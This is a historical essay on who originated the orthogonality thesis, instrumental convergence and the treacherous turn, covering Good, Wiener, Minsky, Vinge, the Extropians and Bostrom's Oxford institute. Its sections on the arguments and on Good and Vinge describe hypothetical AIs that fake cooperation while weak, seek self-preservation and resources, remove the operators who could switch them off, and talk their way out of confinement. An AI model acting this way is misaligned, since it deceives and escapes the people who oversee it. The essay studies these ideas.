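# Did Academic Philosophers Originate the Main AI Risk Arguments or Legitimise Them?

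## What are the three arguments, and who is said to have originated them?

The orthogonality thesis, convergent instrumental goals and the treacherous turn are ideas about how a highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) might behave. Much of the case that such an AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, rests on them. The orthogonality thesis holds that an AI could be extremely intelligent and still pursue almost any goal, however pointless. Convergent instrumental goals, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, help an AI achieve a wide range of other goals. In a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own ends once nobody can stop it. Most writers cite the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran a research institute at Oxford University, for these ideas. He set out the first two in a 2012 article and all three in his book *Superintelligence*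 (2014).

Earlier writers had published versions of the same ideas, and people disagree about how much that matters. LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, has reference pages written by its members. Its page *Treacherous Turn* states flatly that Bostrom "came up with the idea", and its page *Orthogonality thesis* says he originally defined both that thesis and the one about instrumental goals. But on the same forum, Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, had already pointed to Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, which contained two of the three ideas 37 years before Bostrom's book. The novel's central character is a computer worm that learns to improve itself, sets out to preserve itself and gather resources, fakes its own death, grows in secret and then turns on people.

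Academic writers divide the credit a little differently. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) attribute the orthogonality thesis to Bostrom but present his work on instrumental goals as an elaboration of earlier papers by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. Bostrom himself, in a footnote to the 2012 article, called Omohundro's two papers "pioneering" and said that "the underlying idea is the same". Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, wrote in *General Purpose Intelligence* that Bostrom "formalised" the orthogonality thesis, which leaves open the possibility that someone else had the idea first.

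### What the arguments claim

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, asked readers to picture intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible mind at nearly every point. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he meant only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. For example, a gifted woman can devote her gifts to curing malaria or to collecting matchbox labels. The collector need not have made any mistake in reasoning, and if she became more intelligent, she might only get better at finding rare labels.

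The thesis depends heavily on its narrow definition of intelligence. Bostrom borrowed a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, which is all the thesis requires. Even if some moral truths would move any fully rational being that grasped them, a machine might plan brilliantly without the ability to grasp them. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

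The thesis is also a claim about possibility. Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis* puts it in the form "there exists at least one possible agent such that…", which doesn't imply anything about how often engineers would build such an agent. To show that the danger is more than a logical possibility, one has to add that bad or empty goals are fairly likely. Bostrom added this premise. He thought it was probably easier, technically, to build a machine that values only calculating the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. A person can accept the orthogonality thesis and still reject this separate premise.

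The argument about convergent instrumental goals concerns means. A woman who wants to open a bakery, a man who wants to sail round the world and a couple who want to put their children through university have quite different ends, but all of them want savings and all of them want to stay alive. Bostrom's own homely case is the tax return. Nobody has an urge to fill one in, yet people with every sort of ambition do it, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way. He listed five goals of this kind for an AI:

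- self-preservation, since an agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal;
- keeping its final goals unchanged, since a future self with other goals would work towards something else;
- improving its own reasoning;
- better technology;
- more resources.

Giving a machine a modest goal does not necessarily limit the resources it uses. Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count for as long as it had no better use for them. But he qualified the claim in several places. An agent surrounded by equally powerful rivals may lose more than it gains by expanding, and one with reliable expert advice may have little use for greater intelligence of its own. He thought we could predict which means an agent will value, but that its particular actions may still be unexpected.

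The treacherous turn also has an everyday counterpart. A bookkeeper who means to embezzle will be scrupulous during his probation, and the cleverer he is, the more scrupulous he will look. His good record is real, but it is no evidence of what he will do once he alone controls the accounts. Bostrom tells this as a story about engineers in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a passage from *Superintelligence*. For years cars and military robots become safer as they become smarter, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a closed environment, or sandbox, where it behaves better as they raise its intelligence. They let it out, and it stops cooperating.

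This outcome can also occur without deliberate deception. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the final goal of making its sponsor happy, and for a long time the only way to do that is to be useful and charming. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this more reliably. Its goal never changed and it may never have lied, but its greater ability gave it a new option. Bostrom also described an AI that lets its makers shut it down, or malfunctions in some reassuring way, because it expects them to build a successor with similar goals and trust that one more.

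The pi-calculating machine shows how the three ideas connect in one line of reasoning. Such a machine could be superintelligent, meaning far better than humans in practically every field, because a superintelligence could have any goal. It would seek more computers and try to avoid being switched off, because power is useful for most goals. While it depended on people for its computers, it would treat them well, because that would get more decimals calculated. An observer would see the same good behaviour from a friendly machine. Bostrom had reached this point by 2012. His article ends by remarking that if such a machine came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

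The philosopher John Danaher, discussing the book on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions in 2014, treated the treacherous turn separately from what he called Bostrom's basic case for doom. The treacherous turn is a response to the objection that engineers could just test the machine first. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel challenged it in 2016, arguing that a machine with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, since "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". The strength of his argument depends on whether training tends to give machines human values at all, which his comparison with human liars does not settle.

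### The circles where people discussed them

The Extropians were a transhumanist group active in the late 1980s and 1990s. Transhumanism favours using technology to overcome basic human limits. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Morrow had coined the word "extropy", a metaphorical opposite of entropy, in January 1988, according to the Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*. The group was optimistic and at first strongly libertarian. Its mailing list, which Muehlhauser dates to 1991, attracted people such as the economist Robin Hanson, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the programmer Hal Finney. Bostrom, whose *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) is a participant's account, admitted that the quality of transhumanist email discussion varied, "putting it mildly", but thought the best of it was far ahead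 of anything in print. More claimed in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress that most current transhumanism grew from the Extropians, and that Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were among the participants. More founded the movement, so pride may have influenced his claim.

The surviving record of the list is large but lacks the first years. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* puts the original archive at about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. Muehlhauser at first said the private period ended in 1998, but another forum member, Wei Dai, found that the public archive also held posts from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. If someone on the list worked out one of the three arguments in 1993, people's memories may be the only evidence.

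Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, came out of this milieu. In September 1999 he asked the list how the Extropy Institute and similar bodies had started, who had paid for them and how they had become charities. "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know", he added in the post, *History of ExI and Foresight?* (1999). According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the first message on his own mailing list, SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), went out on 6 February 2000. The list discussed superintelligence, transhumanism and threats to human survival. On 27 July 2000, aged twenty, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its stated purpose was to build a self-improving AI that would be friendly to humans, and it turned mainly to the risks later. It published its work online, ran annual conferences called Singularity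 Summits from 2006 to 2012, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Yudkowsky also started LessWrong in 2009, so the forum whose members credit Bostrom grew out of the circle with the strongest rival claim.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, his research group at Oxford, in 2005, and it closed in 2024. It worked on the long-term prospects of humanity, with advanced AI as one subject among several. Bostrom's 2012 article listed his affiliations as the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy and the Oxford Martin School, and it appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* after review by three anonymous referees. The other circles could not easily offer a university affiliation or peer review. But the circles overlapped. In *Announcement* (1998), posted to the Extropians' list, Bostrom introduced a new association for "turning transhumanism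 into a mainstream academic discipline". The 2012 article thanks Sandberg, by then at Oxford, and Luke Muehlhauser, by then head of the Singularity Institute, and it quotes Yudkowsky at length in its opening pages.

### Four candidates and five kinds of credit

People who have looked into the history offer four main candidates for the origin of the ideas. The first is a line of early scientists, above all the British statistician I. J. Good, who wrote from 1959 onwards about machines that design better machines. The second is science fiction, together with the essays of the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. The third is the Extropians and the Singularity Institute, who are said to have developed the arguments in email discussions and online documents before academics wrote them up. The fourth is Oxford philosophy, on the view that Bostrom and his colleagues were the first to turn loose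 talk about dangerous machines into definite claims with stated conditions. Muehlhauser, who compiled the early texts, doubted that any small group of "Great Men" deserved the credit and thought the ideas had changed gradually as they passed among many people.

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "originated", which can mean at least five things:

1. first mention: the earliest dated text in which the idea appears at all, even as a twist in a plot;
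2. first argument: the earliest text that gives reasons for believing it;
3. first general statement: the earliest text that says which agents the claim covers and under what conditions;
4. naming: the text that supplied the term people now use;
5. uptake: the work that caused other people to take the idea seriously.

Different people can originate an argument in different senses, and for convergent instrumental goals they apparently did. Ryan's 1977 novel has a machine that seeks survival and resources, but a story about one machine isn't a general claim about machines. Omohundro argued in 2008 that all advanced AI systems would tend to show such "drives" unless somebody explicitly counteracted them, so he has a claim to having argued for the idea first, and perhaps to having first stated it generally. Bostrom supplied the conditions and the term "instrumental convergence", which he chose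 partly because he thought "drive" wrongly suggested a psychological urge. Comparing these texts can't show who led readers to take up the argument.

Each kind of credit also needs its own evidence. Naming is the easiest to check. A first mention is never quite secure, because an older text may turn up, and hindsight makes older texts easier to find. Muehlhauser, for example, already knew Bostrom's phrase "treacherous turn" when he spotted the idea in Ryan's novel. Uptake is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what people would have believed without the book or article. Legitimising is a form of uptake. A professor who repeats a known argument in a refereed journal, adding nothing, may still be the reason other professors consider it. He would not have priority, the credit for stating an idea first, but he might have done more to spread the argument than the person who did. "Bostrom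 came up with it" could therefore be true of the name, false of the first mention and undecided for the rest, and the answer need not be the same for all three arguments.

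## What had been published before the mailing lists?

Warnings that machines might displace humanity are more than a century older than the Extropians' list. Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, was farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote the letter "Darwin among the Machines". It appeared in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863, according to Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*. Butler made an evolutionary argument that people keep improving their machines and giving them more power to regulate themselves, so machines will in time become the superior race. He recommended "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. His argument doesn't require the machines to want anything, because they surpass us through the improvements we make to them. The three later arguments all concern what a machine would pursue, a question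 Butler did not raise.

The mathematician Alan Turing took up the theme in a 1951 lecture that Muehlhauser quotes. He predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He ended that sentence by mentioning Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), so the borrowing is documented. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning from the same year, in which Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, he thought, we should feel "greatly humbled". He did not explain why a machine would want control, or ask whether a machine cleverer than its operators would let them turn it off.

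### Good's explosion argument

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War, explained how machines might overtake people quickly. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" as soon as people built a machine able to design a better one. He thought it might bring Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Others had already come close to predicting such an explosion. In John W. Campbell's 1935 story "The Machine", a thinking machine set to design a better one improves faster and faster, and in 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann lectured on a level of complexity above which automata could build others more complex than themselves.

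In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how engineers might first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to match a human baby, and a little more to match the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. Some critics held that a machine without pleasure or pain could have no motives, and he replied that a homing missile already behaves as if it had them. He also noticed that a "selfish" machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it enlarge itself instead. This is an early suggestion that a machine could have a reason to preserve itself, but Good attributed that reason to selfishness and did not suggest that an unselfish machine might share it.

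Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its standard form:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. Since people managed to design this one, it could presumably design one better than itself.
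4. The better machines could do the same in turn, which produces an "intelligence explosion" and leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The step from one better machine to an explosion is the least secure in the argument. It holds only if improvements keep coming and machines get better at finding them at least as fast as the improvements get harder to find. In 1962 Good had allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but he thought it "odds on" that it did not.

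His proviso about docility has a different weakness. People are to learn how to control the machine by asking it, which works only if it is already inclined to answer helpfully and honestly, and Good did not say how to make it so. In 1982, as Muehlhauser records, he took a similar line on ethics, suggesting that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems involved in designing an ethical one. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so Good was not mainly giving a warning. flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, which reproduces the central passage, includes his next remark, that people seldom made this point about control outside science fiction, which he thought was sometimes worth taking seriously.

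By 1970 Good was more worried. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He also considered the suggestion that operators could simply cut the power. The machine, he wrote, could recommend its own operators, advising that they be paid well and choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, leaving nobody to switch it off. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians.

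In Good's scenario, the machine starts by giving sound personnel advice and becomes openly hostile only after it has removed the people who could stop it. This closely resembles the treacherous turn. But Good assumed from the start that the machine wanted to take over. He did not conclude that its early helpfulness would be worthless as evidence of its aims, which is central to Bostrom's version.

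### Getting what we asked for

Good worried about machines that seize power, whereas Norbert Wiener worried about machines that carry out their instructions. Wiener was the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science* in 1960, he considered machines that act too fast for anyone to intervene. People might not understand what such a machine was doing until it had finished, so Wiener argued that they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted. For example, a machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. It could do this without ill will, and without being cleverer than people in general.

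Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, developed the same worry in his 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*. He started from tales such as the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the Monkey's Paw, in which a wish comes true in the wrong way. He argued that the more freedom we give a servant to choose the means, the more we risk accidents, and that we may discover the misunderstanding too late to turn back. Careful wording would not be enough, because our goals are themselves ambiguous.

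Minsky thought the greatest danger lay in programs designed to make themselves more powerful. People would be tempted to build them partly to avoid working out what they wanted, and then "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead a program to put its goals ahead of ours. People also credit Minsky with an example about a machine given a mathematical problem, but he took most of his cases here from fiction. In one, Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots built to protect people interfere in every part of their lives.

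### Vinge on confinement

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's paragraph, including the proviso about docility, and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He thought that such a machine would not be anybody's "tool" and that people could not keep it locked up. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house, with little information from outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the readers could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free.

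Vinge's argument depends on the masters wanting the prisoner's advice. They could ignore it, but then they would have had no reason to build the machine. Vinge also assumed that the prisoner would want to get out. This is obvious for a human but needs justifying for a machine, and the later argument about convergent instrumental goals provides a justification.

The table compares these texts with the three arguments as Bostrom later stated them.

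| Text | Orthogonality thesis | Convergent instrumental goals | Treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | absent | absent | absent |
| Turing, 1951 | absent | absent | absent |
| Good, 1959 to 1965 | hinted at | hinted at in 1962 | absent |
| Wiener, 1960 | hinted at | absent | absent |
| Good, 1970 | hinted at | hinted at | argued for in part |
| Minsky, 1984 | hinted at | absent | hinted at |
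| Vinge, 1993 | absent | taken for granted | argued for in part |

Good, Wiener and Minsky all assumed that a capable machine could have the wrong aim, but none of them claimed that nearly any aim could go with nearly any level of intelligence. Muehlhauser points to another passage of Good's, from 1970, as an early picture of a superintelligence pursuing something pointless. In it, Good imagined machines without consciousness that outlive humanity and run a complex society. He gave such a world a value of zero, and preferred it to societies in which most people had lived in misery. But this world is pointless because nobody is there to experience it, not because the machines have a trivial goal. No one in the table argued that machines with quite different final goals would pursue the same instrumental goals.

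### Who had read whom

Good's explosion argument can be traced from writer to writer. Vinge quoted it, and in 1998 Robin Hanson invited comments on Vinge's essay and led an online debate about it. In a selection of fifteen posts from the Extropians email list (1998), the participants argue mostly about speed, the weak step in Good's reasoning, though none mentions Good.

Hanson attacked Yudkowsky's illustration in which computers take two years to double their own speed, then one year, then six months, and so on without limit. He replied that far more people had gone into computer research over the previous half century, but the doubling time had not shrunk in proportion. Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, accepted that computers help to design better computers but saw no reason why growth should be explosive "as opposed to exponential". Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the example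 as an introduction to positive feedback, not as a technical argument. Hanson was eventually exasperated with Vinge too, whose claim seemed to him to amount to "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

Hardly anyone discussed what a superintelligence would want. Hal Finney came closest. He observed that a butterfly knows almost nothing about people but is right to treat them as a possible threat, so humans might likewise predict a few simple things about minds far beyond their own.

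Yudkowsky has said that he got the idea from Vinge. He recalled reading a passage in Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers* about extrapolating technology until prediction breaks down, thinking "Yep. He's right" and knowing at once how he would spend his life. He wrote this down later, but his account is specific to the page, and he had little to gain by inventing the influence. The passage is about the limits of prediction and contains none of the three arguments. His account also doesn't show that he knew Minsky's warning, because Minsky wrote his afterword for a different book, the 1984 edition of *True Names*.

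The evidence about Bostrom is less direct. He joined the Extropians' list in 1995. His paper *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) asks whether a superintelligence could outwit humans into serving its aims despite strict precautions, the question Good had raised in 1970. Muehlhauser cross-references Bostrom's paper beside Good's proposal for an association, but this shows a resemblance rather than borrowing. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) Bostrom argued, as Good had, that human-level AIs would help to build better ones, but by then the idea was common on the list. Posts from September 1998 are better evidence, because they refer to a reply Vinge had made to Bostrom. If Bostrom had read the essay he was commenting on, he had by then read Good's paragraph, at least second-hand.

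Good's 1970 passage on the power switch does not seem to have influenced later writers in this way. Vinge reached much the same conclusion in 1993, but the paper of Good's he quoted was from 1965, so he probably came to it independently. The early Singularity Institute was not looking for predecessors. Muehlhauser complained that Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) cited hardly any relevant work, and listed Good's papers of 1959, 1970 and 1982 among the omissions. As late as January 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, "there are no existing major works to cite".

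Good became a standard reference after that. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with his 1965 proposal. Yudkowsky begins a later paper on the growth of machine intelligence the same way, but ends the quotation just before the proviso about docility. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* also omits the proviso. Readers who know Good only from such extracts will miss the part of his argument that deals with control. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) listed the 1970 article among earlier discussions, and were apparently the first to cite it for what Good wrote about superintelligence.

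Good's argument about why the off switch might fail had been in print for 42 years, and hardly anyone working on the subject had noticed it. This neglect is hard to blame on a lack of academic standing. Good had published the argument in a scholarly journal, the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. When his 1965 paper appeared, he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Turing, Wiener, Minsky and Vinge were academics too, although none of them was a philosopher.

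## Was Nick Bostrom an academic, a transhumanist, or both?

Unlike those earlier writers, Nick Bostrom was a philosopher, and people who credit academic philosophy with the AI risk arguments usually have him in mind. But he was also active on the Extropians' mailing list and co-founded an international transhumanist association. He would be a clear example of legitimising if he was an academic who took up a subculture's ideas, but if he was part of the subculture before he became an academic, both groups could claim credit for his contributions.

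### Student and Extropian

Bostrom grew up in Helsingborg, Sweden, and studied artificial intelligence at university before he found the Extropians. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists it among the subjects of his first degree, which he took at Gothenburg between 1992 and 1994, along with philosophy, mathematics and mathematical logic. He took a master's in philosophy and physics at Stockholm, spent part of 1996 at King's College London on astrophysics and computational neuroscience, and then began a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics (LSE), which he finished in 2000. According to Khatchadourian's (2015) *New Yorker* profile, *The Doomsday Invention*, his adviser in Stockholm taught him precision by scribbling "not clear" in the margins of his papers and offered almost no other comment.

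Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom discovered the list in 1996, after he moved to London, while other accounts date this to 1995. Either way, he was a graduate student who had not yet published anything. The earliest publications on his CV are from 1998, and by then he was trying out ideas on the list before writing them up. In a message to Yudkowsky on 7 December 1998, he said he hoped to spend the Christmas holiday writing a paper on how to control a superintelligence (Bostrom 1998). He signed the message with the name of his LSE department and the address of a web page on the site of David Pearce, a fellow transhumanist.

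In 1996 Bostrom also sent the list an email that used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. In January 2023 he published an apology, calling the email "disgusting" and saying that it did not represent his views, then or now. Critics objected that he had not ruled out genetic differences in ability between groups. Oxford investigated, and according to Bostrom the university told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

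Bostrom's doctoral work and his interest in humanity's future were already hard to separate. His dissertation centred on the Doomsday Argument, which estimates how long humanity will last from each person's place in the order of all human births. Suppose about 100 billion people have been born so far. Your place in that order is unremarkable if 200 billion people will ever live, but extraordinarily early if 200 trillion will. According to the argument, you should therefore think the smaller total more likely than you otherwise would, and so expect humanity to end sooner. The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie had developed this argument, so Bostrom came to the subject of human extinction at least partly through academic work.

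Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom's dissertation baffled his advisers, who respected him but seldom agreed with him and mostly left him alone. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick nevertheless chose it for a series of outstanding dissertations, and Routledge published it as *Anthropic Bias* in 2002. Bostrom had little interest in conventional philosophy because he expected superintelligent minds to make it obsolete. He compared philosophers to people digging a subway line with small shovels when a giant bulldozer is due the next day. He thought they might do better to put up a signpost so that the bulldozer starts in the right place.

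### A more respectable transhumanism

Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association with Pearce, a British utilitarian who hopes that technology will one day eliminate suffering. The better founding date is 1998, though the planning probably began in 1997. Bostrom's CV and Khatchadourian's chronology both give 1997, but the only one of these sources written at the time is Bostrom's message to the Extropians of 2 February 1998. In it he said that the discussions had only just reached the point where he could make an unofficial announcement, and the mission statement he attached gives 1998 as the founding year.

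The founders wanted a general organisation for transhumanists of every political persuasion, not only libertarians. Bostrom writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that they also wanted to escape the "cultishness" some critics had seen in earlier gatherings. The association therefore had a journal and conferences, like a learned society, although membership was free at first and most of its activity took place online. Bostrom drafted its *Transhumanist FAQ*, a long statement of the movement's views. More than fifty people commented on the drafts, and Pearce, Max More and Anders Sandberg contributed parts or ideas.

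Bostrom was also the journal's first editor-in-chief, in 1997 and 1998, by his own account. His 1998 announcement called it the *Journal of Transhumanism*, but the association later adopted the more neutral title he uses on his CV, the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. In 2001, while teaching at Yale, he met the sociologist James Hughes and the philosopher Mark Walker, who by then edited the journal. Hughes became secretary, and the association soon adopted a constitution and registered as a non-profit. It had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries by 2005, and some 4,400 by the time of a later biographical note, Edge's *Nick Bostrom*. In 2004 Bostrom also co-founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank with similar interests.

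Unlike most academics who study a movement, Bostrom helped write its manifesto. But transhumanists wanted their movement to become an academic discipline, so they needed members with academic careers, and few were as well placed as Bostrom to have one.

### Where the early papers appeared

Bostrom published on two tracks for several years, as this selection from his CV shows.

| Paper | Publication | Type of outlet |
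|---|---|---|
| "How Long Before Superintelligence?" | *International Journal of Futures Studies*, 1998 | futures studies journal |
| "Singularity and Predictability" | *Extropy*, 1998 | Extropian magazine |
| "Predictions from Philosophy?" (written by 1997) | *Coloquia Manilana*, 1999 | not among the journal papers on his CV |
| "The Doomsday Argument Is Alive and Kicking" | *Mind*, 1999 | philosophy journal |
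| "Existential Risks" | *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, 2002 | transhumanist journal |
| "Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds" | *Journal of Philosophy*, 2002 | philosophy journal |
| "When Machines Outsmart Humans" | *Futures*, 2003 | futures studies journal |
| "The Superintelligent Will" | *Minds and Machines*, 2012 | philosophy and AI journal |

Bostrom's CV lists nine papers from 1998 to 2002 as journal articles. Five appeared in established philosophy journals and dealt with probability, reasoning about one's own place in the world, or rational choice. Only two dealt with future technology, and neither was in a philosophy journal. The work that established him professionally as a philosopher was thus different from the work that largely made his reputation among transhumanists. The CV doesn't show whether philosophy journals rejected his work on AI or he never submitted it.

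"How Long Before Superintelligence?" is mainly a forecast. Bostrom estimated that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. The paper first appeared in a futures journal, and eight years later, in 2006, he reprinted it with a new postscript in a philosophy journal, *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations*.

"Existential Risks" mattered more in the long run. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential, and in the paper Bostrom sorted the possible disasters into types, including a badly programmed superintelligence. He had a first version ready in 2001, and the journal published it in March 2002. By then Walker had replaced him as editor, but the publisher was still an association that Bostrom had co-founded. Oxford's repository lists *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, which appeared in the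 same journal in 2005, as peer reviewed, though the referees may well have been friendlier to the subject than those at *Mind*.

Bostrom first set out the concept of existential risk at length in a transhumanist journal, but this did the paper no lasting harm. An Oxford University faculty web page listed existential risk first among the things he was best known for, and in 2012, within ten years of the paper's publication, Cambridge opened a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

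Academics had criticised Bostrom's work on AI well before the 2012 article. In 2003, *Futures* devoted a symposium to "When Machines Outsmart Humans", and he replied to his critics in the same volume. That year he also gave a paper on the ethics of superintelligent machines at a systems research conference, and he published a version of it in the *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* in 2006.

### The institute at Oxford

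Bostrom taught at Yale from 2000 to 2002 and came to Oxford in 2003 on a competitive British Academy fellowship for early-career researchers. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and the university promoted him to professor in 2008.

Most of the institute's money came from James Martin, a futurist who had made his fortune in technology. Bostrom's CV lists $1,632,000 from Martin in 2005 and $300,000 from a private donor. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history Sandberg (2024) wrote when the institute closed, about 60 per cent of its income up to 2016 came through the Oxford Martin School, which Martin had endowed. Another 20 per cent came from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. Most of the donors are anonymous, and some may have been transhumanists. But no transhumanist organisation appears among the main funders, and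 Martin's interest in the dangers of the twenty-first century is enough to explain his support.

On its first website, in October 2005, the institute promised to study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition". This is close to the transhumanist agenda, though it does not use the name. The institute's first major project, which the European Union funded between 2006 and 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Transhumanists had argued about this subject for years, and the moral philosophers at the neighbouring Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics also worked on it.

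In those years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. According to Sandberg, they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as scholarship, and sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. Faculty from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels and pushed its hiring in the same direction. The researchers still produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, and Sandberg admits that they wrote some of these to satisfy grants.

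AI was one of several interests until Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. In January 2011 he circulated a draft at the institute's first conference devoted to AI, and the institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on AI safety in 2011 and 2012. Sandberg says that the institute "formalized" discussions already under way among people concerned with AI safety, and gives the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence as examples. This is a modest claim, given that he had good reason to make a larger one. He is less careful elsewhere in the same history, where he lists existential risk first among the concepts "originally invented at FHI", although Bostrom had published that idea three years before the institute existed.

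The success of *Superintelligence* brought in much larger sums. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and about £13 million in 2018. The second grant was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty at the time. The institute grew to around 40 staff, but much of the money remained unspent.

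Sandberg blames the institute's closure on the faculty's slow administration and its freeze on fundraising and hiring from 2020. One of the institute's administrators invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it had taken to get one small grant into the institute's account. The institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg calls his account partial and concedes that the institute neglected university politics and made serious mistakes in dealing with colleagues elsewhere at Oxford. The freeze began about three years before Bostrom's apology for the 1996 email, so the email cannot have caused it, although the decision not to renew contracts came after the apology.

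### Others who belonged to both worlds

Like Bostrom, Max More had both an academic background and a place in the transhumanist movement. More, who co-founded the Extropy Institute, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and completed a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Southern California in 1995. By then he had written the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense, and his career continued mainly inside the movement. The list's leading organiser was therefore a trained philosopher, which counts against a simple contrast between untrained enthusiasts on the list and trained philosophers at Oxford.

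Anders Sandberg took the opposite route. In the 1990s he was a neuroscience student in Sweden, and Bostrom considered him one of the list's most thoughtful regulars. He later worked at the Oxford institute for most of its existence and wrote its history when it closed. He told Khatchadourian that reading the old list was like listening in on the debates of the Italian Futurists or the early Surrealists. Robin Hanson, another regular, became a professor of economics at George Mason University and a research associate of the institute. In November 2006 the institute helped to start a group blog, Overcoming Bias, which later became Hanson's own. LessWrong grew out of it.

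Eric Drexler joined the institute in 2011. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986), about machines that build things atom by atom, was popular with early transhumanists, and mainstream nanotechnologists had since worked to distance themselves from him. Yudkowsky never held a post there, but he spoke at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where AI was one of several topics.

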